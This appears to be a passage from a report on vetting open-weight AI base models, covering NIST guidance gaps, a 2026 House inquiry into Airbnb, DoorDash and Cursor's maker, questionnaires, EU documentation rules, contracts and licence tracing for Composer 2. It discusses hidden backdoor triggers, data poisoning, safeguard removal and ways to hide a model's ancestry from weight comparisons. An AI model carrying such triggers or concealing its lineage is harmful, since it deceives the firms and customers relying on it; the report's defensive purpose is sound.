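They also help with context-dependent flaws, at least those that depend on which group of people the system is serving. NIST counts differences in performance between languages as a form of harmful bias, and suggests measuring how well a system serves each demographic group. A retailer following this guidance would have good reason to write test messages in Polish. NIST gives less attention to flaws that depend on the subject of a conversation. Its closest reference to a model that slants its answers on a political topic is the phrase "geopolitical alignment", which appears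 without explanation in a list of supply-chain risks to test.

Only one of the 200-odd actions mentions backdoors. Under Measure 2.7, NIST suggests that firms use "established security measures" to assess the likelihood and magnitude of threats such as backdoors, compromised dependencies, data breaches and eavesdropping. NIST does not say whether "backdoor" has its ordinary computer-security meaning, a secret way into a system such as a hidden password, or refers to a behaviour trained into the weights. A security officer could therefore reasonably conclude that scanning the downloaded file for malware is enough.

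Two other suggested actions mention data poisoning, which is one way to plant a trigger. The first is to red-team a system to assess its resilience against poisoning. The retailer could try this on its own fine-tuning by slipping some bad examples into a copy of the 20,000 conversations and seeing whether its staff catch them, but it can't do the same for training that the developer finished a year ago. The second, testing for supply-chain risks, is under Manage 3.1 and comes closest to what a buyer needs. Data poisoning is the first example given of such a risk, but NIST doesn't explain how to run the test, how many inputs to try or what result would be good enough.

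NIST also lets the firm set the pass mark for most other tests. This is reasonable for accidental flaws, since the retailer can choose a limit of one error in 500 and calculate that it needs to test 1,500 conversations. But even if all 1,500 were free of errors, the retailer would know almost nothing about whether the model has a hidden trigger.

Assessing likelihood is just as hard. Suppose fraudsters hold 400 genuine orders worth £50 each, the most that the retailer refunds without involving staff. A trigger that got every refund approved would cost the retailer £20,000. The expected loss is £2,000 if the chance that the model contains such a trigger is 10%, but only 20p if the chance is one in 100,000. Nothing in the profile would help the retailer choose between these probabilities, though the retailer can reduce the expected loss in both cases by lowering the £50 limit.

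NIST suggests that firms record the risks they can't measure and explain why they can't. For a hidden trigger, that record may be the most accurate entry in the retailer's file. In the January 2025 version of their profile, Barrett and colleagues added a warning that removing backdoors may be intractable. A buyer that finds a trigger should therefore plan to replace the base model rather than count on training the trigger away.

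### Who is supposed to supply the methods

Defenders of the framework can answer that its purpose is to make someone in the firm responsible for each risk and leave that person to find the best method available, rather than to detect backdoors itself. NIST wrote it for organisations in every sector, and a test procedure detailed enough for a retailer's chatbot would be of little use to a hospital. Detailed instructions from July 2024 would also look dated by now.

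This defence is good but limited. NIST advises firms to keep an inventory of their AI systems, with the base model and version behind each one. That would help a lot at a firm that isn't sure which of its models are open-weight, like many in VentureBeat's survey.

In June NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that gives some theoretical support for continually monitoring and updating AI security rather than relying on a fixed list of tests. The proof extends to AI the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. But a firm that monitors its chatbot's answers will see a backdoor only after someone has used it.

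NIST and others are gradually producing the more technical documents that the defence relies on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft dated 9 November, classifies attacks on AI systems by features such as the attacker's goals and knowledge and the stage at which the attack happens, and describes ways to limit the damage. NIST (2026) is taking comments on the draft until 18 December and hopes it will inform "future practice guides", so buyers may have to wait for those guides to get step-by-step instructions. NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which joins the AI framework to its cybersecurity framework. A summary in the National Law Review mentions the need for due diligence on outside tools that contain AI. By January 2026 NIST was also working on overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

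The *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, from the software-security group OWASP, links 51 generative AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's. It saves a security team a good deal of searching, but knowing which control applies to hidden triggers doesn't show whether a model contains one. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests particular models.

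A search for the newer NIST documents should include "super intelligence" as well as "AI", although the name change has left existing legal definitions alone for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*.

NIST is revising the framework. In a plan published in July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These topics have little to do with suppliers, but if NIST makes similar cuts to the Generative AI Profile, it might drop some of the actions on bias, which are the ones most likely to make a retailer test its chatbot in Polish. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces a planned profile for operators of critical infrastructure. The agency released a concept note for it in April 2026.

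The defence has a weakness even on its own terms, because it is not yet clear who is responsible for what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which covers the handling of AI incidents, says that the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users still needs work. Until someone settles it, a retailer can assign the risk of poisoned training data to the developer even though the developer's licence disclaims all liability.

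### Whether using the framework changes what firms find

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing the flaws found by firms that use the framework with those found by firms that don't. The Berkeley group tried out its draft guidance on existing foundation models and published the results separately. Such a trial can show whether people can apply the guidance, but without a comparison group it can't show whether the guidance helps them find more flaws.

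Two years after the framework came out, Piorkowski and colleagues called the governance of foundation models immature and blamed that immaturity for critical failures. They also said that a firm acquiring a model often doesn't learn how the developer built it or evaluated it for risk. This suggests that many buyers would struggle to complete the Map and Measure work even if they were willing. It doesn't show that the framework fails, because the study did not separate firms that use the framework from those that don't, and the failures might have been worse without it.

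A direct test of the Generative AI Profile would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could plant a different flaw in each of four models, give those and an unaltered fifth to twenty teams, and have half the teams follow the profile while the others used their normal procedures. The teams with the profile would probably find more of the language errors. There is little reason to expect them to do better at finding a hidden trigger, unless someone on the team already knew a method that NIST doesn't describe.

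## What Congress asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker about their checks

Firms rarely publish whether or how they vet a base model. In 2026 a congressional investigation made part of this public for the American companies Airbnb (rentals), DoorDash (food delivery) and Anysphere (maker of the coding tool Cursor). The House's homeland security committee and its select committee on China asked them for test results, internal memos and an explanation for any test they had skipped.

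When the investigation began, Jones (2026) noted in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that both committees are Republican-led. The committees asked only about Chinese models. Airbnb says its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), but the committees did not ask whether it audits those models. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff, although the committees' letters were requests, not subpoenas, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026).

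### The eight requests to Airbnb

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee wrote to Airbnb's chief executive on 29 April. They gave the company two weeks to provide:

1. the name, version, developer and purpose of every Chinese model it was using or trying out, and whether each ran through an API, on Airbnb's own machines or at a hosting company
2. the results of any independent security evaluation of the weights before deployment
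3. for models it reached through an API, the route that customer data took, including every company and server on the way
4. internal comparisons of Chinese models with others, on cost, performance, safety or anything else
5. any assessment of where the training data came from, including whether the developer had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, to copy American systems
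6. any analysis of whether someone had independently audited the weights for hidden or deliberate faults
7. communications with Chinese developers or their intermediaries
8. the amount of customer data the models had processed, by model, type of data and month

A firm with a good inventory could answer most of these requests from its ordinary records, but requests 2 and 6 concern flaws in the model itself.

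The chairmen did not define a "security evaluation of the model weights" in Request 2. A malware scan of the downloaded file would arguably count, as would six months of tests by an outside laboratory. The word "independent" is also unclear. They probably meant independent of the developer, but a bank's validator would take it to mean independent of the team that wants to use the model. They also did not specify which weights they meant. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, so an evaluation of the original download would miss anything that changed during customisation.

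In Request 6, the committees asked more specifically whether anyone had audited the weights for "backdoors, poisoned parameters, hidden data exfiltration mechanisms, or deliberately degraded safety guardrails". Some of these are far easier to check than others. A firm can measure guardrails by sending harmful requests and counting refusals, though this won't show whether the developer weakened them on purpose. Data could leak through code packed into the weights file, the surrounding software or tools the firm lets the model use, since weights can't send data anywhere by themselves. Engineers can therefore scan the code and block outgoing connections. But no audit can yet rule out a backdoor. If Airbnb replied that it had audited the weights, the committees would still need to know the method to tell which faults the audit could have found.

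If nobody had done an audit, Congress asked Airbnb to state whether anyone had discussed that choice and to hand over the messages. This may be the most useful question in the letter, because a firm can answer it completely. Suppose two firms skipped the audit. The subject never came up at the first, while engineers at the second looked for a reliable method, found none, and decided to keep the model away from payments. Both did the same amount of testing, but only the second chose its controls with hidden flaws in mind. ComplexDiscovery advises firms to document a decision not to test as carefully as the tests themselves. Some employees may instead put less in writing.

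### How the later letters improved on the first

Anysphere received its letter on the same day. It had released a coding model, Composer 2, without disclosing that it was built on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so the chairmen asked about disclosure as well as testing. The House Homeland Security Committee's letter to Anysphere (2026) requested records of any attempt to detect backdoors, or the company's reasons for not trying. It also asked what the company had done or planned to do to check base models for poisoned weights before deployment and to tell customers which model was processing their data.

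The chairmen wrote to DoorDash three months later, after what the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) describes as "productive discussions" with both companies. DoorDash had said publicly that its automated code reviewer sent simpler tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to an American model. This pairing had beaten the previous set-up on DashBench, the company's own coding benchmark, at lower cost. The chairmen asked how DoorDash had guarded against test questions leaking into training data, and what it had considered apart from coding performance and cost.

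The House Homeland Security Committee's letter to DoorDash (2026) is also much more precise about security. The chairmen asked for the hash of each deployed file, if DoorDash had used one, and for any quantisation. They listed categories of testing, including file integrity, insecure code, data leaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model reads) and "anomalous or trigger dependent behavior". For each category it had not tested, DoorDash was to say whether the category did not apply, someone else had done the testing, DoorDash had accepted the remaining risk, or another control dealt with it.

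Any firm could copy this format. The retailer with the refund chatbot could report a matching hash under file integrity and mark insecure code as inapplicable because its chatbot writes no code. It could list its £50 limit on automatic refunds as another control under trigger-dependent behaviour, and record that it accepts the risk of smaller losses. This entry would not make a backdoor less likely, but readers could see what the retailer was relying on.

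The chairmen had also become more careful. In April they told Airbnb that firms using Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". In July they acknowledged that running a model on infrastructure the firm chooses can reduce some data risks, and that evidence of distillation would not by itself show that a model's weights were compromised. Distillation matters when a buyer is deciding whether to trust a developer, but whether someone has planted a trigger is a separate question.

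### What the companies told investigators

According to IANS, Airbnb uses one Qwen model in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. A flaw that affected one in a million of those summaries would appear about once every four days, but a test of 1,500 summaries would have only about a 0.15% chance of revealing it. Monitoring after launch therefore matters a great deal at this scale, although staff will notice a rare bad summary only if they can compare it with the original case.

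DoorDash told investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Examining that many models thoroughly would be a large job. DoorDash could switch away from most uses almost immediately, but it estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. A firm that plans to replace a model if a flaw is discovered should know how long the replacement would take.

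Airbnb said in its statement to Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, that it uses a limited number of Chinese models and runs them only through approved US-based providers, which keeps data and operations "separate and protected". The committees agreed that US hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But hosting does not change what the developer trained into the weights. The select committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, told Reuters that risks remain even when firms run the models on their own infrastructure.

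The House Committee on Homeland Security says the committees examined the companies' internal evaluation records. Neither Airbnb's statement nor the reports on the investigation from IANS, Reuters and The Record mention an audit of the weights. So the public knows a fair amount about where these companies run Chinese models and what they use them for, but very little about how they answered the questions on backdoors.

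Thomson Reuters, which owns the news agency, also uses Qwen. A spokesperson said the company had "substantially retrained" the model to meet its standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. Like any fine-tuning, this protects much less against behaviours that never appear in the training examples than against those that do.

### Finding 5 and "Know What Is Running"

The chairmen published their 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China announced it in a press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), whose headline accuses China of trying to get US companies "addicted" to its models. Most of the five findings concern markets and Chinese industrial policy. Only Finding 5 bears directly on vetting. In it, the chairmen conclude that risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, while their behaviour and security can differ "in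 ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the evidence for this finding. Some of it comes from researchers who found that certain Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This context-dependent flaw supports the chairmen's point well, since few buyers would think to mention such topics when testing a coding tool. But the researchers detected it by running the model, so a buyer who learns of the pattern can test for it too.

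The other evidence concerns the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which can build complete cyberattack tools on its own. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after someone spent an estimated $4,400 removing its safeguards. Such misuse is a serious problem for the public, but a firm can learn little from it about whether the original model it downloads is faulty. None of the evidence that Bot Mutiny lists for Finding 5 is an example of a planted backdoor.

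Ordinary evaluations can miss a context-dependent flaw in an American or French model as easily as in a Chinese one. The investigation could not show whether such flaws are more common in Chinese models, because the committees did not request equivalent records about models from other countries.

The chairmen make five groups of recommendations, and the one headed "Know What Is Running" matters most to buyers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want a provenance standard for models and an AI bill of materials. They also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a bar on using them in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. Cursor's customers would have learned at once from a bill of materials that Composer 2 had a Moonshot base, but not whether that base was sound. A bill of materials is most useful later,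 when researchers discover a flaw in a base model and thousands of firms need to find out whether their products use that model.

Lawmakers had already proposed parts of this. In June Bynum (2026) offered an amendment that would require a machine-readable bill of materials, detailed enough for the Defense Department to assess quickly how a new vulnerability affects an AI system. *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, from the House Science Committee Republicans, describes a bill that would have NIST develop voluntary templates for documenting models. The Trump administration has considered a cruder measure, requiring companies to announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. Customers would learn that a model is Chinese, but not how good it is or how the company tested it.

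### How critics and defenders replied

The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that Beijing opposes "politicizing trade and tech issues". Chinese industry experts quoted in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, called the DoorDash inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for US companies and consumers. The embassy and the experts have an obvious stake in the matter, but the committees' narrow scope gives their complaint some substance.

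Before the report came out, American technology companies made a different argument in an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted. They argued that open weights let organisations control their own data and evaluate models for themselves. Seventy-seven companies and organisations had signed by the time ComplexDiscovery published *Open weights, open questions*. They are right that a firm with the weights can run more checks, but that does not show that the firm has run them. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies driven by cost will "as always, ignore security and safety issues", which is a broader claim than the evidence from three companies supports.

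In *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*, Uren (2026) agrees with the chairmen that the United States should develop its own alternatives, because otherwise firms will keep turning to Chinese models. American models might ease worries about Chinese influence, but buyers would still have to vet them.

Ro Khanna, the select committee's senior Democrat, who shares the worry about Chinese models, complained in August that the government's AI testing centre was no longer publishing some of its results. He wanted the centre to keep studying how models manipulate their outputs (Khanna, 2026). Public results are especially valuable to small firms, which can't afford to repeat the tests.

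### The standard questionnaires

Most buyers can't demand a supplier's internal messages, so they send a questionnaire. It is often a standard one, so that a supplier with thousands of customers doesn't have to fill in a different form for each.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a questionnaire called the AI-CAIQ. Its questions follow the association's AI Controls Matrix, a list of 243 control objectives in 18 areas, one of which is model security. Suppliers can post their completed answers in a public registry. This saves work, but at the registry's first level suppliers assess themselves.

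FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about security threats, released a vendor assessment for generative AI in 2024. The firm first describes how it plans to use the AI and what data is involved, and the answers determine how closely to examine the vendor. A tool that reads customers' loan files would get a much fuller review than one that drafts advertising slogans. Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk, maintains a broader questionnaire called the SIG, in long and short versions. It covers the whole supplier, with AI as one subject among others such as office security and disaster recovery.

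The list that the umbrella group for state bank examiners published in September 2026 works differently because the bank itself has to answer. According to Pape, it sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. A bank has strong reasons to be truthful with its examiner, who can ask for the paperwork and return next year. But the bank can tell an examiner only what its supplier disclosed about a base model's training.

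### Which answers deserve trust

The retailer might buy its chatbot from an API provider so that it has a supplier to question. The supplier's answers are most useful when it knows the truth, can prove it and has good reason to tell it. The table applies these tests to seven typical questions from buyers.

| Question | Could the supplier know? | Could it prove the answer? | Reason to tell the truth |
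|---|---|---|---|
| Do you train on our customers' messages? | Yes | Largely, through an outside audit | Strong if the contract forbids it |
| In which countries do you process our data? | Yes | Largely, from hosting contracts and audits | Strong, because a false answer may break privacy law |
| Which base model does your product use? | Yes | Yes, by showing its records to an assessor | Mixed, because an unpopular base could cost sales |
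| How well does it answer in Polish? | Yes, if it ran tests | Yes, by sharing tests that the buyer can repeat | Fairly strong, because the buyer can check |
| What was in the base model's training data? | In outline, if it trained the model | Only by opening the data to an auditor | Weak where the answer could invite copyright claims |
| Has anyone tampered with that data? | Often not | No, though it can show its safeguards | Weak, because an admission would be embarrassing |
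| Does the model contain a backdoor? | Only if it planted or found one | It can demonstrate a trigger but not the absence of one | None for a supplier that planted it |

The last question is nearly worthless. Developers with clean models will answer no, but so will saboteurs and developers who haven't noticed that an intruder poisoned their training data. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model has a backdoor, and that 2% of suppliers with a backdoored model would admit it. A "no" should then lower the retailer's estimate only to 0.98 in 1,000.

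Questions about procedure are more useful. The retailer could ask who could change the training data, who reviewed the changes, and whether the retailer may see the records. A developer can know the answers and prove many of them. Good answers make tampering by outsiders less likely, but they do little to rule out sabotage by the developer.

A questionnaire is most useful for finding context-dependent flaws when it asks for the tests as well as the scores. A supplier might truthfully report 98% accuracy from 5,000 conversations, all in English. If the supplier also shares the test set, the retailer can see in a few minutes that it contains no Polish.

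### When there is nobody to ask

All of these forms depend on somebody filling them in. A firm that downloads an open-weight model accepts a public licence and copies a file, and the developer may not know that the firm exists. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid no Chinese developer, so neither had a customer's leverage to demand answers.

A hosting company can describe its servers, and the partner that helped with fine-tuning can describe the data it added. ComplexDiscovery recommends asking every software vendor to name the base models in its products, including each model's version and developer. But a vendor that built on a downloaded model also knows only what the published documents say about the original training.

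The firm can still fill in the questionnaire itself. For each question, it can note whether the answer comes from the developer's documents, from its own tests, or is missing. Similarly, the congressional letters asked Airbnb questions that it could not have made Alibaba answer. A self-completed form stops a reviewer from treating an unanswered question as a pass, but it can't recover the missing information.

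### The documents that EU law requires

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep documentation and make it available to firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The documents must give a firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. They must include at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of weights and licence, along with instructions for integrating it. The developer must also describe the training data, including its type, its source and how the developer selected and cleaned it. This could help the retailer guess that a model will be weak in Polish.

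The minimum contents listed for buyers' documents leave out test results, while a separate list for regulators includes evaluation results and, for the most powerful models, details of adversarial testing. So a firm may receive a complete set of documents without learning what the developer found when it tried to make the model fail.

Article 53 also exempts many open-source models from these documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must license the model so that anyone can use, modify and distribute it, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The reasoning is that the public already has the important information. But a buyer can't learn from published weights where the training data came from or how the developer protected it.

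The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. A rough estimate of training compute C is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 30 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 2.7 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. A model ten times as large, trained on the same data, would exceed it. A retailer that chooses a small model to save money is therefore more likely to choose one whose developer owes it no documents.

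Licence terms could change this. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is not open-source if it restricts commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The House Committee on Homeland Security reports that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate. Developers that adopt such terms may lose the exemption. Their largest customers would also have a contract with the developer and someone to question.

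### What a contract adds

A contract turns some of a supplier's answers into promises. The most direct form is a warranty, a statement of fact that entitles the buyer to compensation if it proves false. If the supplier warrants only that it knows of no hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor, it owes nothing when an intruder poisoned the data without its knowledge. A warranty that the model has no hidden behaviour would cover that loss too, and give the supplier a reason to look harder. Most suppliers will resist this broader warranty because they can't verify it either.

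Compensation is also limited. Suppose fraudsters use a hidden trigger to take £20,000 in refunds, and the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of £12,000. The retailer loses at least £8,000, and it recovers the rest only if it can show that the trigger was in the model and that the warranty covered it. Standard open-source licences offer no comparable protection because they provide the model "as is".

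Audit rights let the buyer, or an expert it appoints, inspect the supplier's records. They are most useful for checking the items in the middle rows of the table, such as which base model a product uses and who had access to the training data. Many suppliers offer an existing accountant's report instead. Anysphere's public materials, for example, cite a SOC 2 report, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's letter. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses how a company protects its systems and data, but does not test whether the company's model behaves differently when a trigger appears.

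For a model behind an API, a right to be told about changes may be more useful than either of these. The retailer's tests apply only to the version it tested. If the contract requires 30 days' notice before the supplier changes the weights, the base model or the quantisation, the retailer can rerun its 1,500 conversations and its 200 messages in Polish before customers use the new version. It should also ask to stay on the old version if the new one fails. Because it can't inspect the servers, it could send a fixed set of questions every day and look for unexpected shifts in the answers.

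A firm that downloads a model can get some of these protections from its hosting provider and its fine-tuning partner. The host can promise to run the exact file whose hash the firm recorded, and the partner can warrant the data it added. Neither is likely to warrant what the original developer did during training.

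## Cursor's Composer 2 and the problem of tracing a model's licence and ancestry

A firm needs to know which base model it is using before it can check the right licence or ask the right developer for a warranty. In March 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2 without telling Cursor's customers that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An outsider identified the base model within hours because of an oversight in Anysphere's software.

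### How an outsider found Kimi inside Composer 2

Cursor had more than a million daily users when Composer 2 came out on 19 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026). In the launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), Cursor's developer, Anysphere, credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means giving an existing model further general training, so an expert could have guessed that Composer 2 was built on an earlier model, but not which one.

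A developer known as Fynn identified Composer 2's base model by setting up a proxy, a program that relays and records network traffic, between the Cursor application and its servers. VentureBeat reports that one recorded request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The letters "rl" stand for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. Anysphere, Cursor's developer, had blocked this kind of recording for the previous model and soon blocked it again. If Anysphere had chosen a neutral internal name, the proxy would have revealed nothing about the model's origin.

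Anysphere executive Lee Robinson confirmed the connection the same day, and co-founder Aman Sanger said the company should have mentioned it from the start. Robinson added that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Anysphere's own training. Anysphere later used the same base for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

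Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which came out later in March, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. Anysphere compared it with two other Chinese models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on knowledge of programming libraries, on reconstructing a file after many edits, and on predicting the company's private code. Kimi scored 83.2% on the knowledge test, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek did better on the other two tests, but Kimi ran efficiently on Anysphere's systems. The selection criteria include no security tests or licence comparison. Anysphere may have looked at both separately, but customers can learn from the report only why the base model was good for coding.

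### What Moonshot's licence required

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence, a permissive open-source licence, with one extra condition. A user quoted the condition in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum. Any commercial product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the name "Kimi K2.5" in its interface. The condition also covers products that use derivative works, so it still applies if a firm trains the model further.

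Cursor had far too few users to meet the user threshold, but probably exceeded the revenue threshold. WhyOps, a blog, estimates Cursor's revenue at around $167 million a month. The blog also reports that Moonshot's head of pretraining publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence, and that two colleagues backed the complaint and then deleted their posts. But on 20 March Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

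Moonshot is unlikely to sue after that statement, but it did not say whether Anysphere had been obliged to display the name. A copyright owner can offer the same model to different customers on different terms, so Moonshot may have waived the condition in its agreement with Fireworks, or it may have decided not to enforce it. VentureBeat's article describes the use as commercially licensed but says that Cursor may not originally have met the attribution requirement.

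A buyer that gets a model through an intermediary therefore needs to read both the public licence and the intermediary's terms, which can be stricter. Databricks, for example, forbids customers to use the Kimi models it hosts, or their output, to develop anything that competes with those models.

### Reviewing a licence step by step

A reviewer should start by identifying the exact version, because developers change their terms between releases. Moonshot used almost the same display condition for Kimi K2 in July 2025 and for K2.5. It wrote a stricter licence for Kimi K3, whose weights it released in July 2026. Willison (2026) quotes the new clause, which requires a firm to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it runs a "Model as a Service" business and its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over 12 months.

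K2.5's licence set its threshold at $20 million in monthly revenue from a single product. K3's threshold is $20 million a year, a twelfth as high, and counts revenue from the whole corporate group. Almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it, according to Interconnected. Moonshot is seeking up to 30% of revenue in some agreements, according to a Reuters report cited by Exploring ChatGPT.

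The reviewer has to read the licence text, since a label can be misleading. ScanCode LicenseDB, the database of a popular licence scanner, classifies Moonshot's modified MIT licence as permissive. A firm that automatically approved every model with a permissive label would miss the display condition.

The next step is to check the licence's terms on use. Some licences allow research but not commercial products, and others set different limits. BestHub reports that the Chinese company MiniMax still lets people use its M2.7 model freely for self-hosted coding, personal development and non-profit or academic research. The retailer's refund chatbot is none of these, so the retailer would need permission to use M2.7.

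To apply licence terms that depend on scale, the reviewer must decide which users and whose revenue to count. Suppose the retailer's website sells £25 million of goods a month, well over the $20 million threshold. The retailer must display the name if the "product" that uses Kimi K2.5 is the website, but not if it is the chatbot, which earns nothing. The wording could support either reading, and displaying the name would cost less than arguing about it. Under the K3 licence, the retailer probably doesn't need its own agreement because it doesn't sell access to a model. But its hosting company probably does, and the retailer should ask the company to confirm that it has one, because without it Moonshot could force the company to withdraw the service.

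Attribution terms often depend on whether a firm distributes copies of the model. The standard MIT licence requires anyone who distributes copies to include the licence text and the copyright notice. A retailer distributes copies if it ships a small model inside a phone app, but not if it keeps the model on its own servers.

The last step is to check the model's ancestors. Suppose the retailer finds a fine-tuned model labelled with an MIT licence, but its page lists a base model whose developer allows only non-commercial use. Whoever did the fine-tuning can't grant rights that the original developer withheld. The reviewer should follow the chain back to a model that someone trained from scratch, and read the licence at every stage.

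### How often the terms go missing

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected licence information on 1.6 million models and traced the popular ones into about 136,000 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 35.5% of the links from a model to a project, permissive terms had replaced restrictive ones. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences, which often prohibit certain uses, led to a project with the same type of licence.

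These figures probably overstate the number of violations. A programmer can lawfully publish their own code under a permissive licence while the model it loads remains under stricter terms, as long as they pass those terms on. But the figures show that a project's licence label is an unreliable guide to the terms of the model it loads.

A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), checked whether 4,077 models with one of three common permissive labels included the licence documents. Of these models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the GitHub applications in the same study, 74.2% had both. When a model had complete documents, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept its notice.

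The researchers argue that a licence label without the licence text leaves a user's rights uncertain. In practice, a developer who chose "MIT" from a menu would probably struggle to sue someone for relying on that label. The greater danger is that the developer had no right to choose it, and an audit of missing licence files can't measure how often that happens.

### Model cards and bills of materials

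The easiest place to look for a model's lineage is its model card, the page that describes it on a site such as Hugging Face. The card has a field for the base model, but the uploader fills it in and may leave it blank.

An AI bill of materials holds similar information in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) suggest it could include the base models, how each model was derived from the one before it, the main datasets, any models that generated training data or graded answers, the licences, and anyone who can still access or update the model after deployment. An entry for Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5 as the base, continued pretraining and reinforcement learning as the methods, and Fireworks AI as a supplier of training services.

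A product name alone is a poor record because it can change. According to its *Composer* page, Cursor has now become Grok Build, so a firm that had recorded only "Cursor" might not find it in next year's inventory. The base model's name and version would still identify the right licence. But a bill of materials can contain mistakes, and a supplier can leave out a model's parent to conceal it.

### Comparing weights and outputs

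Engineers who have the weights of two models can test a claim about ancestry directly. Because fine-tuning takes short steps, the child's weights usually stay close to the parent's. One simple measure is the cosine similarity of two tables of weights, u and v, each written out as a long list:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom adjusts for the overall size of each list. Identical tables score 1. Two unrelated random tables of 16.8 million weights would usually score within 0.0005 of zero. If fine-tuning changed a table by 5% of its overall size, the score against the original would still be about 0.999.

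Someone who wanted to hide a model's ancestry could defeat this measure by reordering rows and columns so that the entries no longer line up. Many can be reordered without affecting the model's answers, as long as the matching ones elsewhere move too. Practical tools therefore combine several measures.

The networking and security company Cisco released one such tool in April. Its Model Provenance Kit compares two models' architectures, tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and weights, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). It takes five separate measurements from the weights.

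Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models. Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage* reports an accuracy of 96.4% and four missed relationships, all between models that extreme distillation or major structural edits had changed. It also gives an F1 score, which combines missed matches and false alarms, of 0.963:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of related pairs the kit found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of related pairs it missed. Four errors in 111 pairs give an accuracy of 96.4%, so the four missed pairs were the only errors. With FP = 0 and FN = 4, an F1 score of 0.963 means that TP was about 52. Cisco's test therefore contained about 56 related pairs, of which the kit missed 7%, and about 55 unrelated ones.

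A set of 55 unrelated pairs is too small to rule out occasional false alarms. Cisco supplies fingerprints of about 150 base models. If the true false-alarm rate were 1% per comparison and the errors were independent, a firm that compared an unrelated model with all 150 would have a 78% chance of at least one false match. The missed pairs matter more if a supplier is hiding a model's ancestry, because it can choose edits that make the kit miss the match.

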